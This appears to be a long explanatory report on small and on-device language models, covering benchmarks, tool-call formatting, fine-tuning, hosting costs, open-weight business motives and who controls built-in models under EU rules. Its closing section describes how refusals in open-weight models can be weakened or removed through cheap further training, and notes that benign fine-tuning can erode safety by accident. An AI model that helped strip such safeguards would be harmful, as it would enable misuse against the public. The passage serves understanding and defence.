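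| Job | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what kind of request it is | 91.7 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 86.1 | 94.4 |
| Classify a home-control request | 92.9 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| Choose the devices and commands | 50.9 | 56.0 | 81.9 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | 52.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Write the code for it | 38.0 | 34.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 100.0 |

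The small models were about as good as Claude Sonnet 5 at choosing from a short list of labels. They fell well behind when they had to plan, and most also failed at code. Each job had 28 to 116 test cases, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-4B scored similarly at choosing devices but made opposite mistakes. When someone asked for a device the building didn't have, Gemma operated something anyway in 87.2% of cases. Qwen did nothing in 72.7% of the cases where it should have acted. Either model would be a poor choice to control a house, but a single accuracy score can't show that the reasons differ.

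Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the system in a real building and had a person judge the results of 46 requests. Of these, 40 succeeded when Claude Sonnet 5 did everything, 39 when Claude only planned and wrote code, and 36 when local models did everything. The local models' additional failures were all in the more complex automations. Claude also made some strange mistakes. When someone asked for the lights to come on when the living-room door opened, it switched on every light in the house, while the local models correctly replied that there was no door sensor.

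These results don't carry over directly to phones. The local models had up to 26 billion parameters and ran on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. The prompt for choosing devices lists everything in the building and averages about 28,000 tokens. At the speed Oliveira measured on a phone, Gemma 4 E2B would take 70 seconds to process it.

Oliveira had spent five days in April 2026 adding that model and Qwen3-0.6B to an Android word game. At first, the model had to invent a whole puzzle (a word, its category, its difficulty and five hints) in a format the game could read. It got the length of the word wrong in 30–50% of early attempts. It also wrapped its output in formatting marks and translated the field names into Portuguese. A usable puzzle took 2.5 attempts on average, and a batch of seven took more than two minutes.

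Firmer instructions, with examples of words the game would reject, cut the length errors to 10–15%. Oliveira then gave the model fewer and fewer tasks. In the final version, the game picks the word from a prepared list and the model writes three short hints, which takes one or two seconds. If the model fails at this too, the game shows stock hints, so it remains playable even when the model produces nothing usable.

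Oliveira uses a rough estimate to explain why fewer fields helped. If a model gets each field right 85% of the time, it gets all seven fields right in 32% of attempts (0.85⁷) and both fields right in 72% when there are only two (0.85²). These numbers are rough because they assume that fields fail independently, which is unlikely within one reply. The case also covers only one developer and one app, but the home-automation results point the same way.

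### Calling tools, once and repeatedly

An assistant sends email or checks the weather through a tool call, a piece of text that names a program and gives the details it needs. Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a format that labels each piece of information and marks where it begins and ends. If a bracket is missing, the receiving program normally rejects the whole call.

*Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five models with under 2 billion parameters on 100 requests each, running every request with two ways of picking tokens. Each request named the tool and gave every detail, so the models only had to copy the information into the right format. Only five of the 1,000 replies were valid JSON as written. After software removed the surrounding text, the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 75–79% right.

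Formatting errors caused nearly all the failures. Of the 658 replies that still failed, 588 contained no recoverable JSON, and only three had the wrong values in otherwise complete calls. The models were old by 2026 standards, and some had no training as assistants, so current ones should do better. But the requests were also much easier than real ones, where the model has to work out which tool to use.

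A task with several steps is harder because one failure can spoil it. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on conversations with three requests each. The first request left out necessary information, and the other two depended on earlier parts of the conversation. The best model resolved 69.6% of the individual requests but only 39.8% of the full conversations. If each request succeeded independently, the second figure would be 34% (0.696³), so most of the drop comes from compounding individual failures. By the same calculation, a model that resolves half of the requests would complete one conversation in eight.

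### What constrained decoding repairs

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the format, and the model picks from the rest. If a price field must hold a number, for example, the model cannot put the price in quotation marks.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on 14 tasks with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With constraints, every model produced valid output on all 14 tasks, whereas the weakest models had done so on only 11 without them. The content also improved, because some errors were only errors of form. Llama 3.2 1B's content score rose from 0.77 to 0.99, higher than the 0.78 that the 3-billion-parameter version scored without constraints.

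Models still made errors of meaning when their output was constrained to a set format. One task required both a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search, with or without constraints, because the format allowed a list with a single call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls, but the body of its email was just the numbers 1 to 5. In the home-automation tests, restricting the models to devices that exist would have stopped few of the unwanted actions, because 53 of the 70 commands they issued for impossible requests already named a real device, though not the one the user meant.

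Constraints can also make answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with under 3 billion parameters may need to write out its working, and a rigid format leaves no room for it. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid format. Larger models can be harmed too. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints raised one weak model from 0% to 75% but lowered a model with 405 billion parameters from 92.5% to 35.0%. Letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer should avoid some of this, though it uses more tokens.

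How much constrained decoding slows a model depends on the software. Chavan found that one tool slowed most models by less than 4% and another by 9–13%. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school mathematics problems, and gave fewer answers that were both correct and usable than a carefully optimised prompt did. A developer should therefore test both methods on the actual task. Constrained decoding is clearly worth using for tool calls, where most failures in the simplest tests were format errors.

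### What fine-tuning repairs

Fine-tuning can do more, because it changes how well the model does the task itself. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained small models to name the relation between two people, places or organisations in a sentence, such as employer or place of birth. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) covers a ticket-hall assistant for a transit system, and *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) covers detecting anxiety in social-media posts. All three compare fine-tuned small models with leading closed models that were only prompted.

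| Task | Fine-tuned small model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming relations (scale of 0 to 1) | Qwen2.5-0.5B: 0.83 | GPT-5.4: 0.69; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.66 |
| Transit assistant, core tasks (out of 100) | Qwen3.5-4B: 91.3 | GPT-5.4: 91.4; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90.0 |
| Detecting anxiety (scale of 0 to 1) | Qwen2.5-3B: 0.812 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 0.806; Claude Sonnet 5: 0.846 |

A model with half a billion parameters beat GPT-5.4 in these tests, but the comparison favoured the small model. It had trained on up to 200,000 examples labelled in the way the tests required. The closed models were given no examples, ran at their default reasoning effort, and got no credit for a sensible label worded differently from the official one. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that assigns labels instead of writing text, also beat them after training on the task. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore attribute the small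 model's win to training on the task, and don't claim that small models are inherently better at it.

The comparison is still relevant for someone who has thousands of labelled examples. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a language-learning service that already uses such a model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to find 34 grammar concepts in learners' sentences. The model outperformed GPT-5.4, which had supplied its training labels, on test sets that people had checked. Any systematic errors in GPT-5.4's labels may have carried over to the small model.

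How much fine-tuning improves a small model depends on what the model can already do. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter coding model from 71 to 100 correct answers out of 108. The largest improvements came in models that already followed the required format but often chose the wrong answer. The smallest models improved too, but stayed well behind.

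There is less evidence on tasks that require several actions. *String* (2026) describes a system in which a model operates simple apps by writing commands. On 20 new tasks, fine-tuning raised the number solved from 12 to 14 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 13 to 16 for Gemma 4 E4B, which matched the untuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma. With so few tasks, those gains could be chance. The drop in Qwen3.5-4B's output from 346 tokens per task to 122 is more convincing, and it happened because the model no longer had to explore the system or retry malformed commands. On a phone, that drop alone would let the model finish writing its output for each task almost three times as fast.

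Fine-tuning helps least with requests that the training examples don't cover. The transit assistant matched the closed models on its core tasks but did worse than them on adversarial cases, which are requests meant to trick or mislead it. Some people in a public ticket hall will make such requests, so the operator would still need a way to catch them or pass them to a person or a larger model.

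## When is a small or local model the cheaper choice, and who profits from releasing one?

A developer whose task suits a small model can save money by using a smaller model and by running it on the user's device or the developer's own hardware. The first saving is very large. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). On 27 November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B cost $0.10 and $0.25 for the same amounts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies, according to overfeed.news' *Qwen adjusts pricing for three models on OpenRouter* (2026). The small model costs 1/80 as much for input and 1/160 as much for output, even when it runs in a data centre. Moving it to the user's device or the developer's own hardware can save only part of the small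 remaining cost, and often costs more in total.

### Why a shared server is hard to beat

Servers save money through batching, which means putting many users' requests through the model together so that they share each read of the weights.

Qwen3.5-9B has 9.7 billion parameters, which take up 19.4 GB at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can read about 3,350 GB a second from its memory. Companies that rented one in mid-October 2026 paid about $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), although the median advertised price was $3.53.

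- With one user, each token needs a 19.4 GB read, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. The chip can write at most 173 tokens a second, at a cost of $4.40 per million.
- With 64 users, each step reads the same 19.4 GB and perhaps 4 GB of the users' own caches, which takes 7 milliseconds. The chip can write about 9,100 tokens a second, at 8 cents per million.

Real servers are slower than this, and increasing the batch size helps less and less, because the server must read each user's cache separately and computing power eventually becomes the limit. The Stanford-led study of local models found the same pattern in energy use when it compared a Mac with a data-centre chip.

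### What local use costs when it looks free

Running a model on a phone someone already owns uses very little electricity. At the rate measured on the iPhone 16 Pro, generating a million tokens takes about 43 watt-hours, or roughly three full charges, which costs less than a cent at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Charging also wears out the battery, though. If a replacement costs $100 and a battery lasts 1,000 full charges, three charges cause 30 cents of wear. The hosted Qwen3.5-9B generates a million tokens for 25 cents and is far better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the phone test. The wear costs nothing to people who replace the phone before its battery needs replacing, so for many owners local use is almost free.

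Electricity matters more on a desktop computer. The Mac in the Stanford-led study used about 15,000 joules per query, or 0.08 cents' worth. The same money buys about 3,300 output tokens from the hosted model, which is more than most replies need. (Halving the Mac's figure, which may be too high, would still leave the cost at 1,700 tokens' worth.)

Hardware and working time usually cost more than either. A company with its own server has to pay for enough capacity to handle the busiest hour, and for someone to update the software and deal with failures. An app that runs a model on phones needs testing on many devices, a large download and an alternative for phones that can't run it. Even the small Android word game took Oliveira five days.

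### Fifty million tokens a day

Suppose an app has 5,000 users who each make ten requests a day, with 800 tokens in the prompt and 200 in the reply. That makes 40 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a day. An H100 running continuously could handle a million such requests a day if it generates tokens at half the speed limit for 64 users and processes prompts at 20,000 tokens a second. The app alone would then use 5% of the H100's capacity.

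The table uses the rental price as a stand-in for the cost of owning the chip, since the rent has to cover the purchase, the electricity and the building, plus the rental company's profit.

| Option | Cost per day | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra through a paid interface | $720 | The developer, per token |
| Qwen3.5-9B through a paid interface | $6.50 | The developer, per token |
| Qwen3.5-9B on an H100 at 5% utilisation | $66 | The developer, mostly for idle time |
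| Qwen3.5-9B on an H100 at 60% utilisation | $5.50 | The developer, with other projects paying for the rest |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter model on users' phones | about $4 | The users, almost all in battery wear |

At 60% utilisation, other work fills most of the chip's time, so the app pays a twelfth of the rent. The phone figure assumes that reading a prompt token takes a fifteenth as much energy as writing one. On that assumption, each user's phone uses about 0.8% of a full charge a day. A 4-billion-parameter model would use up roughly $10 worth of battery, which is more than the hosted bill for a model over twice its size.

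By these numbers, a dedicated H100 becomes cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra at 4.6 million tokens a day, when it is busy less than 1% of the time. It becomes cheaper than the hosted small model only at about 500 million tokens a day, when it is busy half the time. It is hard for one app to keep an H100 that busy, because its users tend to be awake at the same hours. A hosting company can combine customers from different time zones.

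Cheaper chips improve the case for owning. Nvidia's L40S rents for $0.97 an hour (Mills, 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*), which would bring the dedicated option down to $23 a day. An RTX 5090 gaming card has a little over half the H100's memory bandwidth and could probably handle this load. At the 2025 price of $2,500, spread over three years, the card, a computer to hold it and the electricity would come to roughly $4 a day. That is less than the hosted service charges, but an hour of maintenance a week, at $100 an hour, would add $14 a day and make the card more expensive than the hosted service.

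The hosted price also keeps changing. Between 15 and 20 November 2026, the daily bill at OpenRouter's listed price for Qwen3.5-9B would have ranged from $2 to $9. On 1 November, the cheapest host listed in *Qwen3.5-9B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) would have charged 93 cents for the same work. Per token, that is less than a third of what the H100 would cost even if it never stood idle, so the host either had a cheaper set-up than the one assumed here or was selling below cost to win customers.

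If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each request, the hosted bill would rise from $6.50 to $31.50, and each user's phone would use another 6% of its battery charge each day.

Running a model on users' phones appeals to developers financially mainly because someone else pays for inference. The hosted small model costs about 47 cents per user per year, which a paid app can easily cover, but a free app with ten million users would owe $4.7 million a year. If the model runs on their phones, the developer pays nothing for inference, however many people use the app.

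### How fast prices fall

The best recent estimate of how quickly hosted models get cheaper comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They used prices from April 2024 to October 2025 to estimate how the cost of reaching a fixed test score changed over time. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the whole test by the lowest price on offer. Comparing token prices alone would miss the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning.

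Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of reaching a given score on science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Across all models, the rate was almost half that. There were only 21 data points for software tasks, too few to rule out the possibility of no progress.

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. They reasoned that anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. But overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 price changes in 90 days, 97% of them on open-weight models. The median change was 21%, and four in ten changes went back to an earlier price. Running costs don't swing back and forth like that, so the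 factor of 3 may include some changes in profit margins, although short swings matter less over 18 months.

The average also covers a wide range of rates. For models in the highest band of science scores, the price of a given level fell by a factor of 31 a year. In the lowest band, it fell by a factor of only 1.7. Prices probably drop quickly after the first models reach a level, then more slowly as they approach the cost of the hardware. Hosted small models may therefore get cheaper only gradually for simple tasks. Even at a factor of 1.7 a year, the $6.50 bill would shrink to $1.30 after three years, which matters to anyone buying a card to use for that long.

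Cheaper tokens haven't made the newest models cheaper to use. As token prices fell, the total cost of running a test on each new model stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Phones and the price of memory

Phone hardware, by contrast, is getting more expensive. Memory costs have risen by about 350% since last year, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), from the market research firm IDC. The main cause is that manufacturers have moved production to the memory that AI servers use, according to Counterpoint Research's *2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record* (2026).

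IDC counted 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter of 2026, down 22% from a year earlier, and expects no recovery before 2028. *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (Singh, 2026) reports a slightly smaller fall. Cheap phones have been affected most. Memory made up 59% of the component cost of phones under $400 in early 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026).

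Makers of cheap phones may respond by including less memory. *Big downgrade* (Gangwar, 2026) describes an unconfirmed leak that budget Android phones will have 4 GB in 2027 and basic mid-range ones 8 GB. The leak is consistent with the cost figures. A 4 GB phone can't realistically fit a 2 GB model alongside the operating system and other apps. Many buyers are also keeping their phones longer, so developers can't count on new hardware spreading quickly.

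Expensive memory affects servers too, but a server's users share its memory. Giving each of the example's 5,000 users a 2 GB model takes up to 10,000 GB of phone memory, while one H100 with 80 GB could serve them all. People with the cheapest phones are therefore the least likely to be able to run a local model, though they might benefit most from one because it needs no data connection.

### Should agents run on small models?

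*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by a group at Nvidia, argues that small models should do most of the work in agents. An agent breaks a large job into many calls to a language model, and most of these calls are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool or extracting a date. The paper argues that small models are good enough for these calls, easier to adapt to the exact format that the surrounding software needs, and cheaper. It estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1/10 to 1/30 of the time, energy and computation needed to serve a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

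Agents also produce their own training data. The paper suggests that a developer should:

1. record the agent's calls to a large model and remove private information
2. group the calls into recurring tasks
3. choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on 10,000 to 100,000 of the recorded examples
4. send those tasks to the small models, keep the large one for the rest, and retrain as needs change

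The group estimates that fine-tuning takes only a few hours on a graphics processor. Ten hours on a rented H100 would cost $27, so the main expense is the labour of preparing and checking the examples. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly favours using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

One objection is that a large model understands language better in general and will therefore do better even on narrow tasks. The Nvidia group replies that fine-tuning makes up the difference, and that agents split problems into steps too simple for broad understanding to matter. The tests of fine-tuned models support the claim about fine-tuning. The claim about simple steps is weaker, because a model or person has to split the problem first, and small models planned poorly in the home-automation tests.

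A small model's mistakes can cost more than it saves on tokens. In the 50-million-token example, each request costs 1.4 cents less with the small model. If someone paid $30 an hour spends a minute fixing each failed request, each failure costs 50 cents. The saving disappears once the small model fails about 3 percentage points more often than the large one. If software can catch the failures and retry, the small model can fail much more often and still be cheaper.

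The other serious objection is that batching requests to fill a server is easier with one general model than with a dozen specialized models that each handle only one kind of request. The Nvidia group accepts this point but says the answer depends on the case. It considers the matter unsettled, though it expects better scheduling software to help.

This objection has become stronger since 2025. The paper compares the costs of ordinary small and large models, but a mixture of experts can be large and still cheap to serve. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses about 4 billion parameters at a time, cost as little as $0.03 for input and $0.09 for output at the end of October, according to *Gemma 4 26B A4B API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Most hosts charged more than that for Qwen3.5-9B. According to *Qwen3.5 9B*, the host Doubleword shut down its service for that model on 30 October 2026 and recommended the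 much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash instead. In a data centre, a developer may no longer need a small model to get a low price.

Nvidia's economic argument still holds when the alternative is one of the most expensive models. If 80% of the requests in the example went to the hosted small model and 20% to GPT-6.2 Astra, the daily bill would fall from $720 to $149. Running that 80% locally could save at most another $5 a day.

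### How much people use small open models

Small models dominate downloads on Hugging Face, but downloads are a poor guide to use. Automated systems may download the same file every time they start, and a model running offline sends back no usage data, so download counts don't show how many people use a model or how much text it generates.

Hosting companies' token counts show heavy use of open models in general. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI's paid interface handled at the end of March 2026 and 800,000 times the daily volume of the example app, which helps explain how a host keeps its chips busy. Cloutier and colleagues credit the recent boom to models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which are far too large for a phone. So although small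 models lead in downloads, the growth in paid use of open models seems to come mainly from large ones.

### Why companies give weights away

The developer of an open model pays for the training, but other companies can sell access to the model. Seven hosts offered Qwen3.5-9B in November 2026, and under its Apache 2.0 licence they owe its developer, Alibaba, nothing. Most of the direct benefit goes to customers, because competition keeps prices low. A developer that releases weights therefore usually hopes to earn money from something else.

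Nvidia is likely to sell more hardware when the use of models grows, whoever made them. It has published small models, including the Nemotron-H family with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and ChatRTX, a product for running models on its gaming cards. Xiaomi, which publishes the MiMo models, could benefit similarly by selling more phones. But a device maker doesn't have to release its weights to benefit this way, and Apple keeps its on-device models closed.

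Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a company that starts with its free Qwen weights may later rent Alibaba's servers or pay for a larger model. Free weights have also attracted many developers to Qwen. Their existing software and fine-tuned versions give them a reason to choose the next Qwen model too.

Meta has explained its reasons for releasing models more openly than most companies. In an open letter in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Llama should become an industry standard, as the Linux operating system had, so that Meta would never depend on a competitor's closed technology. He also pointed out that Meta did not rely on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost its rivals. Releasing Llama probably hurts those rivals too, though the letter did not present that as the aim. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear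 that capable open models will make language models interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the profit margins of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

These motives are weaker when the developer has a leading model to sell. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, in the same month as Zuckerberg's letter. In 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed and released only the smaller Muse Glimmer. Google likewise keeps its Gemini models closed and releases the smaller Gemma models openly. Liquid AI, which has no chip, phone or cloud business to support, publishes its weights but attaches conditions to commercial use.

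Small models are the easiest for companies to keep giving away, because they do little damage to sales of a flagship model and can introduce developers to paid products. The supply of new small models is therefore fairly secure for now, but it depends on a few companies' plans for their other businesses.

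## Who can change, watch or stop a model once it runs on the user's device?

A company that releases a small model's weights gives up most of its control over the model, while one that builds a closed model into a phone keeps much of that control, even though both models run on the user's hardware. The powers that matter most are the ability to change the model, see how people use it, refuse to serve someone, and withdraw it.

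| Power | Cloud model | Closed model built into a device | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the model | The provider, at any time | Apple or Google, through updates | Anyone with a copy |
| See its use | The provider | Mainly the app that calls the model | Only the software that runs the model |
| Refuse a user | The provider, by closing an account | Apple or Google, by device, region or app | No one, though an app store can reject an app that contains the model |
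| Withdraw the model | The provider | Apple or Google, by replacing or deleting it | No one, once people have copies |

Running a model on a device therefore doesn't give the device's owner control over it. An iPhone owner has about as little say over Apple's built-in model as over a cloud model, although the user's text can stay on the phone.

### Apple's model and the end of adapters

A Mac owner can get a reply from AFM 3 Core Advanced, Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, with one typed command, but can't choose which version of the model runs. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, studied the model from the outside because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, recording which files the Mac read, how much memory and power it used, and how the model answered. Simon concluded that users cannot tune the model or "pin" it (keep one version). An app developer may spend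 weeks adjusting instructions to suit one version, then find that they work less well after the next system update.

Developers could tune Apple's earlier on-device model with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for one task while the original weights stay fixed. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter took up about 160 MB. Apple still kept a good deal of control, because developers had to train a new adapter for each version of the model and needed Apple's permission to include one in a finished app.

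Apple's last adapter training toolkit does not work with its 2026 operating systems, all numbered 27. A developer whose apps relied on adapters asked for a new toolkit and was told, in *Adapter Training Toolkit* on the Apple Developer Forums, that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27. Apple still uses adapters itself. Simon found that the public interface loads the base model together with an adapter made for it. Apple's catalogue also lists small draft models, which speed up text generation, for 135 uses.

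Simon guesses that Apple retrains its own adapters for each release, while outsiders' adapters would break with every update. That would explain why adapters were a burden, but not why Apple took the option away from developers who were willing to retrain. Those developers have lost a useful way to improve a small model. Christou and Tsoumakas found that fine-tuned small models scored 0.92 at naming relations in human-labelled biographies, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5.4. A developer who wants similar results on an iPhone now has to supply a separate model and find room for it.

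Apple also controls what its model will answer. On the Mac that Simon tested, a separate process held two 300-million-parameter models that, judging by their names, screen requests. Apple could make the screening stricter or looser without changing the main model.

Users get some efficiency in return. Apple's model and its safety models used 2.0 GiB of memory shortly after a long request, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class. On 20 mathematics problems, Apple's model used about a third of the energy of the best open version Simon tried, but it ranked last of four for accuracy.

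### Google's models on Android and in Chrome

On Android, a system service called AICore downloads and updates Gemini Nano and applies safety filters, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. The version depends on the phone, with the second generation on the Pixel 9 and the third on the Pixel 10. An app can check which version it is using but can't choose another.

Google also rations the model. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists three limits on an app:

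- It gets a "busy" error if it makes too many requests in a short time.
- It can exhaust a longer-term allowance, such as a daily one, for battery use.
- It can call the model only while it is the app on the screen.

These rules protect the battery, but they also let Google decide how much an app may use a model on the owner's own processor. Capawesome, which sells tools to app developers, warns that Gemini Nano does not work on a phone with an unlocked bootloader, so owners who unlock it to replace the operating system would lose the model.

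Chrome manages its built-in model itself. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser tests the computer's graphics processor and then downloads a version with about 2 or 4 billion parameters. Chrome checks for updates whenever it starts and switches to a new version without interrupting the user. If the disk gets too full, it deletes the model, even in the middle of a session. A web page cannot detect which version it is using, but a person can look it up on one of Chrome's internal pages. A company's administrator can disable the model on staff computers.

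Ellis runs a teaching website whose pages use a version of an AI software library from about five years earlier. The pages still work because each one names the version it needs. On a Google forum, Ellis asked whether people could install an older Gemini Nano in the same way (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). Steiner replied that the browser handles updates "transparently". This is convenient for most websites, but it makes it hard to repeat an experiment or a lesson a year later.

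Many people did not know they had the model. Chrome has downloaded it in the background since 2024 and may use up to 4 GB of storage for it, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, makes a similar complaint about Android in *DMA* (2026), citing reports that phones silently install models of several gigabytes that their owners cannot remove.

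Built-in models still offer privacy benefits. Google says AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of requests or replies, and Apple says it does not train its models on users' interactions. But the app that calls the model handles the request and the reply, and can send them anywhere its permissions allow. These protections also depend on Google and Apple, which could change their systems in a later update.

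### What the EU is forcing open

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that regulation has to secure rival assistants' access to phones because most people carry only one phone, and an assistant that can't work properly on it can't reach them. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law on the largest digital platforms, requires Google to give competitors the same access to Android's features as Google's own services have.

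On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set out Google's obligations on AI. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, including wake words, reading the screen and carrying out tasks in other apps. Two concern the models themselves. Google must let other companies' assistants use preinstalled models such as Gemini Nano on equal terms with its own services. It must also let other companies install and run their own models under the same conditions as Google's, and share them with other apps.

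The right to share could help open models a great deal. If every app on a phone could use the same copy, instead of downloading its own, an open model would have some of the advantage Gemini Nano gets from already being on the phone.

The decision does much less for control over Gemini Nano. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that the draft measures covered customising the built-in models as well as using them. The Commission's summary of the final decision, however, focuses on equal access and performance, and includes nothing that would let a user keep an old version or remove the model.

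Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of the features, and until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. For five of the features, it may require rival assistants to pass a certification process, which it runs with independent bodies. These five let an assistant read other apps' data, understand the user's situation, use other apps in two different ways, and change system settings. The two features for on-device models are not among the five.

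The Wolters Kluwer article objects that these five are the ones a rival needs most, and that Google will be judging its own competitors. Some criteria are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and no simple test can show whether it is. Google can also suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

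Google argues in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) that the final measures undermine Android's security. Apple (2026) had already objected to the draft in May, warning among other things that wake words could lead to accidental recording. Both companies benefit from keeping rivals out, but the danger is real. An assistant that can read every message and act in every app could do serious damage if someone tricked it or if its maker were dishonest. That is a good reason to certify assistants, but not to have a competitor run the certification.

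Alphabet, Google's parent company, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. Filing such a case does not suspend the decision, so the 2027 deadline stands unless the court orders otherwise. The Commission cannot fine Google in this type of proceeding, as it explains in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). To impose a fine, it would need to investigate separately whether Google had complied.

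Apple responded to the same law by holding back its new assistant. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), it announced on 8 June that the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's operating systems, although Mac users there would get it. Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. According to Reuters' *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026), the Commission replied that Apple had asked for an exemption, failed to get one and then decided not to launch.

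Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen on 30 June, but the talks did not end the block (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reported that the two sides were still giving different accounts in mid-August. Whichever account is right, a European could own a phone capable of running the assistant and be unable to turn it on.

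### How much control a downloaded copy gives

An open-weight model avoids most of these restrictions. Its user can keep the text on the device, work without a connection, and choose when to change versions. A clinic, for instance, could test one version thoroughly and then use it for years.

Open weights also protect people who don't run the model themselves. When Doubleword closed its service for Qwen3.5-9B, its customers could take the same weights to another host, along with any versions they had fine-tuned. By contrast, developers who had trained adapters for Apple's model could not move them anywhere.

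The privacy of an on-device model depends on the program that runs it. An app may record requests to find faults or upload them to improve the product. Using an open model in such an app may be no more private than using a closed one. People who want privacy need to check the app's network traffic or run the model with software they trust.

Phone makers also keep some power over open models. iPhone users usually install apps containing these models through Apple's store, and Apple can reject or remove the apps. On Android, the operating system controls how much memory and background time an app gets, which is why the Commission included both in its decision. Laptop owners have much more freedom, because most laptops run software from any source.

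If no one can change a copy of a model, no one will repair it either. When researchers discover a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, but many people will never install it. The model's knowledge also goes out of date, and eventually someone has to adapt the software that runs it to new devices.

Owning a copy also gives users little influence over the next model. They can alter every weight of Qwen3.5, but only Alibaba decides whether to release another open Qwen model and what goes into it. Because so many other models build on Qwen, Alibaba's choices about training data can affect a very large number of products. Fully open models such as Olmicro reduce this dependence because outsiders can repeat their training. But an independent group would find it much harder to pay to train a model as heavily as the leading small ones.

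### What the developer can no longer do

A cloud provider can screen every request and reply. It can detect and ban accounts that are working on the same fraud, and change the model so that their method stops working. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't do any of this with their copies.

Some of this loss comes from running models locally, not from their openness. Because AICore keeps no record, Google can't notice that someone has spent a week using Gemini Nano to write fraudulent messages. It can only filter each request separately. The filtering may also be incomplete, since Capawesome tells its customers that the model's open-ended replies are not moderated and that they must check the output themselves. Google makes developers solely responsible for the safety of their apps.

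Anyone with an open model's weights can weaken or remove its refusals through further training. The model learns to refuse during post-training, and this behavior is stored in its weights like any other skill. This further training costs far less than building a model, and they can then share the altered copy. Filters around the model offer no better protection, because the person running it can leave them out.

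Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that even harmless training examples could do this. A shop that fine-tunes a small model to answer customers' questions may therefore make it less safe without knowing it, and should retest its refusals afterwards.

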